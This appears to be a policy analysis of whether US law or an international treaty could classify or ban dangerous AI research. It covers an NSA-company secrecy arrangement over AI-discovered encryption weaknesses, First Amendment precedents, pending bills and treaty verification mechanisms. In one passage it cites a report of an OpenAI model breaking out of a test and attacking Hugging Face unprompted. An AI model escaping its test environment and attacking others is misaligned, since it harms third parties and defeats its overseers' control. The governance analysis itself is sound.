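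Before Trump signed the June order, the James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, made a similar case about models. It endorsed a proposal for companies to give CAISI access to models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. It warned that any formal choke point would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. But the informal system may be open to the same abuse, since an administration that negotiates in private can favour a friendly company without having to explain why.

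The NSA's expertise is a better argument for the informal route here than it would be for AI research generally, because the agency knows far more about codes than about training methods. Faisal cites a New York Times report that the NSA has spent recent months running its own AI-driven tests of encryption standards.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because a weakness that the public doesn't know about could help it read other countries' messages. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the agency had already found these weaknesses and kept them for its own use, but he has no evidence that it did. He points out that the government's process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He wants people outside the intelligence agencies to take part in such decisions. In December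 the NSA urged everyone to upgrade, which reduces the weaknesses' value to its own codebreakers and counts against the suspicion that it put spying first, at least by then.

### What an informal arrangement leaves uncontrolled

Nobody has published the criteria the companies and officials used, so an outsider cannot tell whether they withheld too much or would treat the next result the same way. In its 2012 findings on bird flu, the NSABB set out a standard and recorded how its members voted, so critics could argue with both. For the December decision, critics have only a few sentences from each party.

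Secrecy also made the warning harder to understand. The agencies called the discoveries a "significant threat" but said the same day that there was no immediate threat. Prince sounded urgent, while Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA, thought the wording was meant to push slow organisations to act. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, issued one short statement late on 3 December. Soghoian observes that it named no affected algorithms and did not appear to address the private findings. He understood that the experts who knew the details were "sworn to secrecy" and risked losing access to further information if they spoke.

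Because officials had not named the unsafe systems, other people guessed which they were. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and on 5 December an American official told Caputo and colleagues that nobody needed to hoard food. Soghoian worries that panic will make organisations replace their encryption too quickly and break important systems. The officials could reasonably reply that naming the systems would have shown attackers where to look. But a fuller public statement, agreed in advance, might have avoided much of the confusion, since most of what OpenAI and Anthropic said on 5 December seems no more dangerous than what the agencies had said three days earlier.

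A researcher who disagrees with an employer's agreement to withhold a result has no official decision to appeal, whereas an inventor under a secrecy order can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. The reported request also went further than the NSA's voluntary scheme of 1981. It asked the companies to stop the research itself, while the 1981 scheme asked academics only to submit finished papers.

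The public also cannot check whether the companies complied. OpenAI and Anthropic could lawfully resume the work at any time, and the findings could be stolen as long as the companies hold them. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises a similar concern about any codebreaking method the laboratories discover, given how easily hackers have exploited AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, but the public cannot verify this.

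The arrangement does not bind anyone outside it. All eight companies that endorsed the warning are American, and OpenAI and Anthropic pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". A university mathematician or a Chinese company that found the same weaknesses could publish them or hand them to a government. Two companies have already found them separately within months, so a third discovery seems likely. The companies can make another discovery somewhat harder by having their own models refuse to help develop such attacks, and they say they are strengthening those safeguards, but refusals would not affect someone using a sufficiently capable open model.

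Companies would probably be less cooperative about AI training methods than about codebreaking results. OpenAI and Anthropic could not easily sell an attack on encryption, and publishing it would have endangered their own systems, which use the same encryption as everyone else's. They lost little besides some scientific credit by withholding it. They already have commercial reasons to keep a valuable training method from rivals, but they would want to keep using it. A request to stop looking for better training methods would interfere with their main business, and a company that agreed would have to trust competitors in the United States and abroad to do the same.

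## Proposals for a United States law to classify AI research

The codebreaking arrangement of 2026 worked because two companies were willing to cooperate. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher ask how Congress could make secrecy about AI research compulsory. Under the two complementary policies they describe, developers would need government approval to train or release powerful models, and agencies would classify dangerous research. Publishing classified research would carry penalties like those for disclosing other official secrets. Mark and Scher call both policies sound but do not specifically urge Congress to prioritize them. Much of their paper is about whether such laws could survive in court.

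### Whether any agency already has the power

Mark and Scher conclude that no agency can now classify private AI research, so Congress would have to pass a law. The ordinary classification order does not reach work that a company or university does on its own, and courts have become less willing to let agencies find new powers in old statutes. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance must show that Congress clearly granted it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. Mark and Scher expect courts to apply the doctrine to AI, where private investment passed $100 billion in 2024. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

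The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the existing law most likely to be stretched to restrict AI research. President Biden relied on it in a 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked before any court ruled on it. Mark and Scher point out that the Act exists to secure supplies for national defence. It might let officials collect information about large training runs, but it offers little basis for forbidding publication of a method.

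Mark and Scher's conclusion is slightly too strong, because the Commerce Department already licenses private transfers of technology and could try to narrow its exemption for published research. They mention these export rules only in a footnote. The department would cite the 2018 export control statute, and opponents would invoke the major questions doctrine, replying that Congress never clearly authorized a licensing system for scientific papers. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the doctrine should not ordinarily apply to national security and foreign policy. But three justices in the majority relied on it in February 2026, when the Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law. An agency that restricted AI papers under the 2018 statute would therefore risk losing before a court reached the First Amendment.

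Congress could name training methods as a category in a new statute and leave the details to officials, without listing every dangerous method. *Loper Bright* requires judges to respect a law that explicitly gives an agency discretion, as long as Congress supplies what the Court calls an "intelligible principle" to guide it.

The Trump administration has not claimed the power to classify private research. According to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, the administration's June 2026 order creates a classified designation, "covered frontier model", which the NSA's director controls. The designation applies to finished models with advanced hacking abilities, so it would not cover a paper on how to train such models more cheaply.

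### How a court would treat the ban

Mark and Scher distinguish classic prior restraints, such as a court order against publishing an article, from administrative ones, such as a licensing system. They treat classifying research as a classic restraint, which courts almost never allow, and approval of models as an administrative one, which courts accept more readily if the procedure is fair.

The distinction between classic and administrative prior restraints is not always clear. Under a born-secret rule like the one for nuclear weapons, a researcher may publish only after officials declassify the work. This is in effect a licensing system, and a poor one, because the Atomic Energy Act sets no deadline for an answer and does not require the government to prove its case. A law modelled on the Act to classify AI research could be struck down as an administrative restraint as well as a classic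 one.

Classification did not by itself stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, so the government had to ask a court for an order. Officials who classified a training method would likewise have to enforce the decision by seeking an injunction before publication or prosecuting someone afterwards.

Mark and Scher apply Justice Stewart's test for an injunction but attribute it to the Court's unsigned opinion in New York Times Co. v. United States, which held only that the government had not met its heavy burden. All nine justices wrote separately. Justice Marshall stressed that Congress had considered giving the executive such a power and refused. A statute on AI research would answer his objection, so it would strengthen the government's First Amendment argument as well as its claim to have the authority to act.

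A law classifying AI research would not supply evidence that publishing a paper would cause harm. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive potential the way the makers of the atomic bomb had demonstrated the bomb's. The government could make a better case now. Leicht's August 2026 essay *Locked Down* cites an OpenAI model that broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face without instruction. But that incident is evidence about a model, and a court would still want to know why publishing a paper on cheaper training would surely and immediately cause such an attack.

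Prosecuting people after they publish avoids the rule against prior restraint, but the First Amendment still applies. A law that punishes writing about particular training methods restricts speech based on its content, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn law. Preventing mass casualties is a compelling interest. Drawing the law narrowly would be harder, because a ban might cover thousands of harmless papers and still achieve little if a Chinese laboratory published the same method a month later. Mark and Scher cite *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), where the Court upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money and said that a law need not be perfectly tailored. But that ban left candidates free to discuss any subject.

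Prosecutors also hesitate to bring cases over leaked secrets, since a trial may reveal more of the secret. Mark and Scher give the example of Ben-Ami Kadish, whom the government arrested in 2008 for passing documents to Israel. Some contained Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, but prosecutors did not charge him under the Atomic Energy Act. An AI case would be at least as awkward, because the government would have to prove that a method was dangerous by explaining what it could do.

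#### Algorithms, weights and company research

Mark and Scher compare a language model to a skyscraper, whose plans serve both structural and expressive purposes. They argue that the First Amendment probably covers training algorithms, because engineers write, read and argue about them, but probably not weights, because nobody discusses a trillion weights one by one. The argument about algorithms is persuasive, and it is a problem for a classification law, which would target the algorithms they think courts protect. The argument about weights relies on their misreading of *Bernstein*.

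They also list cases in which courts upheld limits on software, including one about a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. All of these cases concerned tools that people ran, not papers explaining how a tool works.

Mark and Scher suggest that corporate research may get less First Amendment protection than academic research. This looks doubtful because the lower standard for commercial speech mainly covers advertising, and a technical paper does not become an advertisement just because a company wrote it. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of pharmacy records to drug marketers, reasoning that creating and sharing information is speech even when the motive is profit.

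Mark and Scher's analysis of AI-generated speech matters more now that AI systems draft research papers. They doubt that a model has speech rights, but they expect courts to protect a person who uses one to communicate. They add that readers have rights too. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. On that reasoning, a company could not lose protection for a paper merely because its model wrote it, and Americans could claim a right to read a foreign laboratory's methods.

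### *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*

The Supreme Court has once upheld a limit on speech for national security reasons without requiring proof of immediate harm, a ruling that Mark and Scher emphasise. The Humanitarian Law Project, an American group, wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party and Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The government had listed both as terrorist organisations, and federal law makes it a crime to give such groups "material support", including training. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court ruled for the government by six votes to three. It accepted that the law restricted speech, but reasoned that even peaceful help frees a violent group's resources for violence. The government did not have to show that either group was about to attack the United States.

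Mark and Scher apply this to models. A developer who openly releases a dangerous model also saves bad actors costs they would otherwise face, so a court might accept a risk that is not immediate as grounds for restricting the release. They think the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons would persuade a court more easily than the risk of humans losing control of AI. They do not extend the argument to research papers, though a government defending a publication ban surely would.

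The argument for extending *Holder* to AI research would be weak. *Holder* concerned a criminal penalty, not an order or licensing requirement that stopped speech beforehand. The law also covered only help given to listed groups or in coordination with them. Chief Justice Roberts emphasised that anyone could still speak and write independently, even in the groups' favour, and said the Court was not suggesting that a ban on independent speech would be constitutional if that speech helped terrorists. A researcher who publicly posts a training method is speaking independently. A company that posts model weights is arguably doing the same, which weakens Mark and Scher's own use of the case.

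*Holder* supports a narrower law. Congress could make it a crime to teach an unpublished training method to a foreign military laboratory on an official list, and a court would probably uphold the law. Export controls already restrict some of this teaching.

### How long the rules would take

Mark and Scher find that if Congress passed a law and told an agency to write the criteria, the ordinary procedure for a significant federal rule would be much too slow.

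| Step | Time, according to Mark and Scher | How Congress could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| White House review of the proposed rule | Up to 90 days | Exempt the agency, or set a deadline too short for the review |
| Public comment | 30 to 60 days, or 180 for complex rules | Waive the comment requirement |
| White House review of the final rule | Up to 90 days | Exempt the agency, or set a deadline |
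| Approval to collect information from companies | Up to 208 days | Exempt the agency from the Paperwork Reduction Act |

The first three steps take 210 to 360 days at these limits, not counting the months officials need to draft the rule and answer comments. If methods improve threefold to tenfold a year, a threshold based on training compute would be out of date by a factor of roughly two to four after 210 days and three to ten after 360. Each revision would have to go through the same process.

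The steps that Mark and Scher list add up to 268 days, not 208. The lower figure leaves out the final 60-day White House review. However, their list comes from a 2011 guide by the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, and 120 of the days are for clearing two notices, apparently inside that office. A new agency could work faster. It could also take comments on its forms and on the rule at the same time, so the last row of the table would overlap with the others.

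Agencies can already skip public comment for rules on military or foreign affairs functions, and for "good cause", such as an emergency. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), a federal appeals court accepted a good-cause claim for security rules on foreign pilots that the government had issued in 2003, more than a year after the September 11 attacks. Mark and Scher cite a 2012 government survey that found agencies had issued about a third of rules without advance notice. But courts sometimes reject good-cause claims, as a district court did in its ruling against the federal mask mandate for public transport, so Mark and Scher want Congress to grant the exemptions explicitly. Congress has done something similar for export controls, which are largely exempt from the usual rulemaking procedure.

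The delays matter less for classification than for licensing, because a born-secret law would bind researchers from the day it took effect and an official who classifies a particular document does not have to invite comments first. But public comment can expose an overly broad rule, as it did in 2015, when computer security researchers persuaded the Commerce Department that its draft rule on hacking tools would cover their everyday work. An agency that defined dangerous AI methods without comment could easily make the same mistake and learn about it only after researchers had stopped sharing harmless results.

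### One paper, three authors

If a paper reported a tenfold cut in training compute, keeping it secret would withhold the equivalent of about one to two years of ordinary progress, depending on which estimate of that progress is right. The paper could come from a university group, an AI company or an independent blogger, and Congress could choose any of three rules.

| Author | Born-secret rule | Licensing with court safeguards | Review duty by contract |
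|---|---|---|---|
| University group | Cannot publish until officials release the paper | Probably publishes within about ten weeks | Free to publish, unless members signed an agreement |
| Company | Keeps the method but faces new security duties | Unaffected if it never meant to publish | Must submit drafts if its staff signed |
| Blogger | Breaks the law, but the method is already public | The same | Unaffected, unless formerly a government or cleared employee |

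#### A born-secret rule

Suppose the law made secret any unpublished method with a compute multiplier above 5. The university group might not know that the law applied. Some multipliers grow with scale, so a method could show a multiplier of 4 on a small cluster and 10 on a large one, and officials might later decide that the group's notes had been secret for months. Once the group knew, it would have to wait for officials to act and could not discuss the work with students who lacked security clearance. If it published anyway, the government could seek an injunction, but would probably lose unless the judge loosened Stewart's test as Judge Warren did for the hydrogen bomb article.

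Classifying a training method would make it harder for a company to use, even if the company would have kept it secret anyway. Staff who trained models with the method would need clearances, and many researchers at American AI companies are foreign nationals. The 1954 Atomic Energy Act dealt with a similar problem by giving private industry access to some nuclear secrets, and an AI law would need such a provision from the start.

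If a blogger published a discovery, officials would learn of it when everyone else did. They could get the post taken down, but not the copies other people had made. If the law copied the Atomic Energy Act's test of intent, prosecutors would also have to prove that the blogger at least had reason to expect harm to the United States or an advantage to a foreign nation. A hobbyist who wanted to train models cheaply could plausibly deny having had any such reason.

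#### A licence with the *Freedman* safeguards

Ronald Freedman showed a film in a Baltimore theatre without first submitting it to Maryland's censors, although the state conceded that the censors would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction and set out the safeguards that the encryption rules in *Bernstein* lacked, chiefly a quick decision and a requirement that the censor go to court and win. In 1971 the Court approved customs seizures of obscene imports after reading into the law a limit of 14 days to start a court case and 60 days to finish it.

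A licensing scheme for AI papers on that model would delay the university group by at most 74 days, unless the agency won in court. The agency would find it difficult to win, because a training method is ordinary scientific speech, while Maryland's censors were looking for obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. The *Freedman* safeguards make a licensing procedure fair, but they do not give officials a reason to refuse a licence. A judge would still ask for something like Stewart's showing of damage, and would probably not find it in a general efficiency gain.

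The company would not apply for a licence because it had no plan to publish, so the licensing office would see mostly university papers and miss many of the most valuable methods. If the licensing system lacked the safeguards, the blogger could lawfully ignore it, as Freedman did. If the system had them, posting without a licence would be an offence, but the punishment would come after the method had spread.

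#### A duty to submit drafts

Frank Snepp, a former officer of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), had promised in writing to submit anything he wrote about the agency for review. In 1977 he published a book on the fall of Saigon without doing so. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court nevertheless held 6–3, without hearing oral argument, that he had breached his duty, and it gave the government all his earnings from the book.

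Of the three rules, this one is the most legally secure because the author agreed to it. It could cover company engineers who receive security clearances, for example to see the government's classified tests of hacking ability. Grant conditions that require university researchers to submit their papers are legally riskier, since a judge rejected one in a 1991 case about artificial heart research. The rule would not cover a blogger who has signed no agreement.

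Under a duty to submit papers for review, officials could request changes to a paper on a company's own training method but could not require them until Congress allowed such methods to be classified. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court held that the CIA could remove only classified information that was not already public, and a company's training method is not classified. The penalty, loss of royalties, would also be mild for scientists, who gain jobs and reputation from papers but seldom royalties.

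### Bills and plans of 2025 and 2026

The main proposals before Congress would protect AI secrets from theft or control finished models, but leave authors free to publish. The Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act, from Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly, comes closest to covering algorithmic secrets. According to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*, it would have the NSA write guidance on protecting model weights and architectures from foreign spies and saboteurs. The guidance would cover models that match or exceed human experts in areas such as cyber operations, or that can improve themselves. A version of each report to Congress would have to be public. S. 5252, introduced in August 2026 and referred to the Banking Committee, aims to stop foreign adversaries from extracting "key technical features" of closed American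 models, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5252 (119th)* (2026). It appears to target distillation and similar copying.

Other proposals borrow from nuclear regulation more directly, but apply it to models:

- The ATOMIC Act, from Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs, would have the Energy Department test the most advanced systems for nuclear risks, including whether they reveal sensitive weapons information. KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* reports that it would cover only developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, and would protect their trade secrets.
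- *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for treating AI "the way America already treats nuclear materials". Agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, based partly on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear sites, and independent examiners would work inside the companies.
- A House "kill switch" bill of July 2026 would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.

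The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, also compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons at a conference in June, according to *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе*, a Russian news article (Antipov, 2026). He was defending tight control over access to models, which he linked to the risk that others would steal American technology and use it against the United States.

The broadest bill is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Unlike a secrecy law, the bill would push companies to tell the government and the public more about safety.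 But it could also create the staff that a research reviewer would need, since it would establish CAISI in law with $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

The elections of November 2026 improved the chances that Congress will pass some AI law. Democrats won a Senate majority of 56 to 44 and at least 259 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A bill still needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and President Trump opposes binding rules. Overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks measures against the theft of model weights could attract that much support. He does not list research secrecy among the popular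 measures, and it would divide people who agree about theft because it would stop American researchers from publishing their own work.

### Objections from open research and civil liberties

Critics of government secrecy in AI have so far focused on the review of models, but much of their criticism applies more strongly to papers. Merve Hickok objects that under the June order the NSA's tests are classified, the government does not have to give Congress an unclassified summary, and the public cannot use freedom of information law to see the results. She writes that academics and small companies therefore cannot learn where the threshold is (Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*). Under a classification law, the same people could go to prison for crossing a threshold they were not allowed to know.

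A partial remedy would be to publish the threshold and classify only the method of assessment. Michelle De Mooy recommends this for models in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), and points out that export rules have published such limits for decades, including key lengths for encryption. A compute multiplier would be harder to apply as a limit than a key length, because anyone can count the bits in a key, but the same technique could fall below the multiplier in one set of experiments and exceed it in another.

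Civil liberties groups have opposed both of the main precedents. The Electronic Frontier Foundation supported Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute represented former intelligence and military employees who argued that prepublication review, of the kind upheld in *Snepp*, was slow, vague and open to favouritism. A federal appeals court ruled against the employees in 2021. AI researchers would probably face similar problems, since reviewers who risk blame only for what they let through have an incentive to delay.

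Universities also worry that enforcement would fall on foreign scientists. In May 2026 Congress was considering a programme against trade secret theft that resembled the China Initiative, an earlier Justice Department campaign. Critics feared the programme would damage the university research it was supposed to protect, according to *House bill brings fresh debate over trade secret theft in academia* (Ritti, 2026). A classification law would give such a programme many more potential offences to pursue, because a conversation between a professor and a student could disclose a secret that neither had stolen.

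Leicht accepts that the security risks are real and expects the state to take more control whatever its critics say. He fears that intelligence agencies or political appointees will end up controlling frontier AI without any checks, and he looks for security measures that distribute some of the power. Rebecca Gibbons argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. Mark and Scher only partly answer the worry about unchecked power. They want clear standards and access to the courts for companies whose models the government blocks, but for researchers they mostly point to the Atomic Energy Act's declassification procedures, which give authors no hearing and set no deadline for officials to reply.

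## Proposals for an international ban on some AI research

An American secrecy law would bind only the people the United States can punish, but a method becomes public as soon as one person anywhere posts it. If officials stopped a group in California from publishing a cheaper way to train models, a group in Paris that found the same method could still publish it, and American companies would read it. The Californians could move abroad, or their foreign co-authors could finish the paper without them. A national ban would therefore work best on methods that nobody abroad is close to finding, and even then perhaps for only a few months, because rival laboratories often make the same discovery independently.

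Barnett and Scher see a similar weakness in a larger step, halting frontier AI development in the United States alone. They expect other countries to continue and eventually build dangerous systems. They still see some value in a U.S. halt, because it would allow more time for negotiations, and the sacrifice would show other governments that the United States took the danger seriously.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they think the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. Both figures are guesses about how long it takes to build a leading model. Publishing a method gives no such delay, because readers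 can start using it the same day.

### The November 2025 draft agreement

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, wrote a full example treaty with fifteen articles and notes on each. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that Scher and colleagues hope nearly every other country would join. The restrictions would last until researchers could show that such systems were safe, which could take decades.

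The draft would control both chips and research. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require American and Chinese inspectors to approve smaller runs above 10²². Anyone who owns more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips provide would have to keep it in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

The chip limits would weaken if methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with an unmonitored cluster could reach the forbidden level only very slowly. But if better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, then after two years the same 16 chips could match a 10²⁴-operation model in about 81 days. If the cut were tenfold each year, they would need about a week.

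Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute requirements by 7.2x, equal to nearly two years of progress at a threefold annual rate. The 77x figure from Gundlach and colleagues would make it almost four years. An approach unlike today's neural networks might need far fewer chips, in which case counting chips would accomplish little.

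#### What the draft restricts

Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- Better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute needed.
- Methods for training across scattered computers, which would let developers avoid monitored facilities, and methods designed to get around the compute limits.
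- Advances in manufacturing AI chips.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A proposed international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which states would have to monitor and open to review, and "prohibited" work, which they would have to prevent. Most algorithmic insights relevant to publication would be controlled. States also could not help with prohibited research anywhere by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The list is long so that each government is responsible for its part if a company in one country hires a researcher in another to operate chips in a third.

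Each state would need an agency that keeps in touch with researchers whose work comes close to what is banned, and penalises violations. It would also need a secure way for people to report forbidden results they found by accident, which the American physicists of 1940 lacked. Scher and colleagues think the penalties may have to be severe, but they also suggest paying researchers to do other work. They cite as a precedent a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

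Signing the treaty would not by itself let the United States enforce the ban on publishing. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a plurality of the Supreme Court reasoned that no international agreement can free the government from the Constitution's limits, a view lawyers now widely accept. A professor who wanted to publish a prohibited method could still rely on the First Amendment.

#### Publication and funding first

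In their notes, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start by restricting the publication and funding of dangerous research domestically. They reason that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so making such work socially unacceptable would discourage many of them before any inspections. They also cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to voluntary limits on some recombinant DNA experiments.

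For the United States, this advice combines the easiest step, refusing to fund research, with the hardest, forbidding people to publish it. The document's example timetable is also slower than the advice implies. Governments would negotiate research restrictions only in the third of six stages. In the second, the United States and China would tell each other about their most consequential AI systems each year, but the disclosures would exclude algorithms.

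#### Who updates the list

The Coalition Technical Body's research division, with a representative from each member state, would interpret the categories, answer researchers' questions and redraw the boundaries when needed. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would oversee the agency, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency the agency's head could change the boundary at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The American rule-making that Mark and Scher describe is much slower and can take most of a year. Researchers could ask for a change but would have no right of appeal. Other member states could recommend amendments to the treaty, but only the Council could adopt them.

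The agency would also keep a list of approved training techniques. Any run above 10²² operations could use only techniques on the list, so a new method would be unlawful at that scale until officials approved it, even if nobody had classified the research behind it.

#### What stays free

Research on specific uses of AI would remain unrestricted as long as it did not improve general abilities. The draft lists medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. People could keep running existing models and train small ones, using fewer than 10²² operations, without approval. The agency could also make exceptions for larger projects such as self-driving cars and safety evaluations.

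The status of safety research is less clear. The plan depends on researchers working out how to make advanced AI safe, yet Article VIII does not explicitly exempt this work. Some of it would be hard to separate from capabilities research, because a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

### How inspectors could check

A treaty that bans research needs some way to detect violations. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 verification mechanisms but takes no position on which research to ban. He considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, a well-known company that mostly obeys the law, and academics or small groups with strong convictions and little money.

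The main difficulty in enforcing a ban is detecting small experiments. Scher cites a 2025 analysis by Peter Barnett, which found that developers had produced about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips. Most people don't own that many, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Testing whether an idea still works at large scale takes many more chips, so it is easier to detect.

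Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research, which would make a ban easier to enforce. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut total research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves, which would make enforcement easier in some ways and harder in others. Monitoring software would raise fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people, but software is easy to copy and harder to detect than a team of scientists.

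Scher divides the 28 mechanisms into four groups and ranks each group by informally weighing effectiveness against privacy, difficulty and the development work still needed. He does not score each mechanism for intrusiveness or reliability. He considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering the best ways to find secret projects. For known organisations he prefers automated checks of code and of what people ask AI systems to do, because software could search for violations and involve a human only when it found one.

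The measures closest to a limit on publication rank low. Prepublication review is eighth of the twelve mechanisms for known organisations, and keeping existing algorithms and data from spreading is last of three in its group. If leading laboratories neither published nor leaked their methods, outsiders would have to rely on open research, which Scher puts perhaps several months behind the frontier. This would delay a forbidden project at the start but would not show whether it had since made progress. He says algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure. A state that had already stolen some could keep using them, and might guard them from further theft.

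### One suspected laboratory

Suppose the American government suspects that a laboratory in China is testing a forbidden training method that cuts training compute to a third. Inspectors monitor the laboratory's large cluster, but it may also have eight unmonitored H100s in an office, which the draft would allow. At the chip speed the draft assumes, eight H100s could in about a day and a half perform 10²¹ operations, roughly what a typical innovation in Barnett's analysis needed.

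The table applies Scher's mechanisms to this laboratory. The ranks are his, while the intrusion ratings reflect what each mechanism would collect.

| Mechanism | Rank in group | What it would reveal | Intrusion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | 1 of 8 | Who ran the tests, and where | Low | Someone on the team must come forward |
| Intelligence on known suspects | 2 of 8 | Chip rentals, hiring, messages | High | Eight chips leave few traces |
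| Interviews | 4 of 8 | Contradictions between researchers' accounts | Medium | Researchers can lie |
| Searches | 5 of 8 | Notes, code and test results | High | Inspectors must know where to look |
| Lie detectors | 7 of 8 | At most, a reason to ask more questions | High | Unproven for screening |
| Sting operations | 8 of 8 | Whether staff would join a secret project | High | No evidence about past tests |
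| Automated code review | 1 of 12 | The method, if staff submit the code | Medium | Staff can omit code or trick the software |
| Resident auditors | 2 of 12 | Unexplained projects | High | They see only declared premises |
| Software on work devices | 3 of 12 | Files about the method | High | Staff can use other devices |
| Signed statements by staff | 6 of 12 | Nothing, if all of them lie | Low | Useless against a skilled adversary |
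| Registration of research plans | 7 of 12 | Whether the laboratory declared the work | Medium | Nobody registers a secret test |
| Prepublication review | 8 of 12 | The method, if the authors submit a paper | Medium | Authors can post it without asking |
| Records on request | 10 of 12 | Gaps between paperwork and computing | Medium | Weaker evidence than auditors provide |
| Tests of the laboratory's models | 11 of 12 | An unexplained gain in ability | Low | No access to secret models |
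| Review of training runs | 1 of 5 | The method, if used on the monitored cluster | Medium | Misses the eight chips |
| Monitoring of AI use | 2 of 5 | An AI system writing the test code | High | Users can disguise requests |
| Classifying chip activity | 4 of 5 | Patterns that look like experiments | Low | A new method may look like an old one |

The other eleven mechanisms would reveal less in this case. Secure workplaces without personal devices would make cheating harder, and public warnings from leaders or briefings for researchers might encourage someone to report it. A search for unknown projects adds little when the suspect is known. Inspectors would learn nothing from monitoring chip design and manufacture, and they would learn nothing from reviewing training data unless the method changed the data. Limiting chips to approved models, and preventing AI systems that can do research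 from being built or spreading, would deny the laboratory an AI assistant but would not show what its staff had done. Protecting other laboratories' secrets would only limit what this one knew at the start.

The laboratory's choices therefore matter more than the number of mechanisms. If it used the method to train a large model on its monitored cluster, reviewers would probably notice an unapproved technique in the code. If it used only the eight chips, the Americans would depend almost entirely on human sources. If AI systems ran the experiments, there might be no staff to come forward. Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem, because their owners could use them to run both the experiments and the AI systems that design the experiments. He is uncertain overall how easily governments could verify a ban.

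Publication is different, because a paper posted online is its own evidence, although inspectors might never identify an anonymous author.

Under the draft, if the United States raised a concern about China, China would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. An inspection would require the consent of the whole Executive Council, so China could refuse one on its own territory. If it agreed, inspectors acceptable to both sides would get access within 24 hours. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected state no right of refusal, though Scher notes that no member has ever used its short-notice inspections. He suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches instead.

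### Objections and replies

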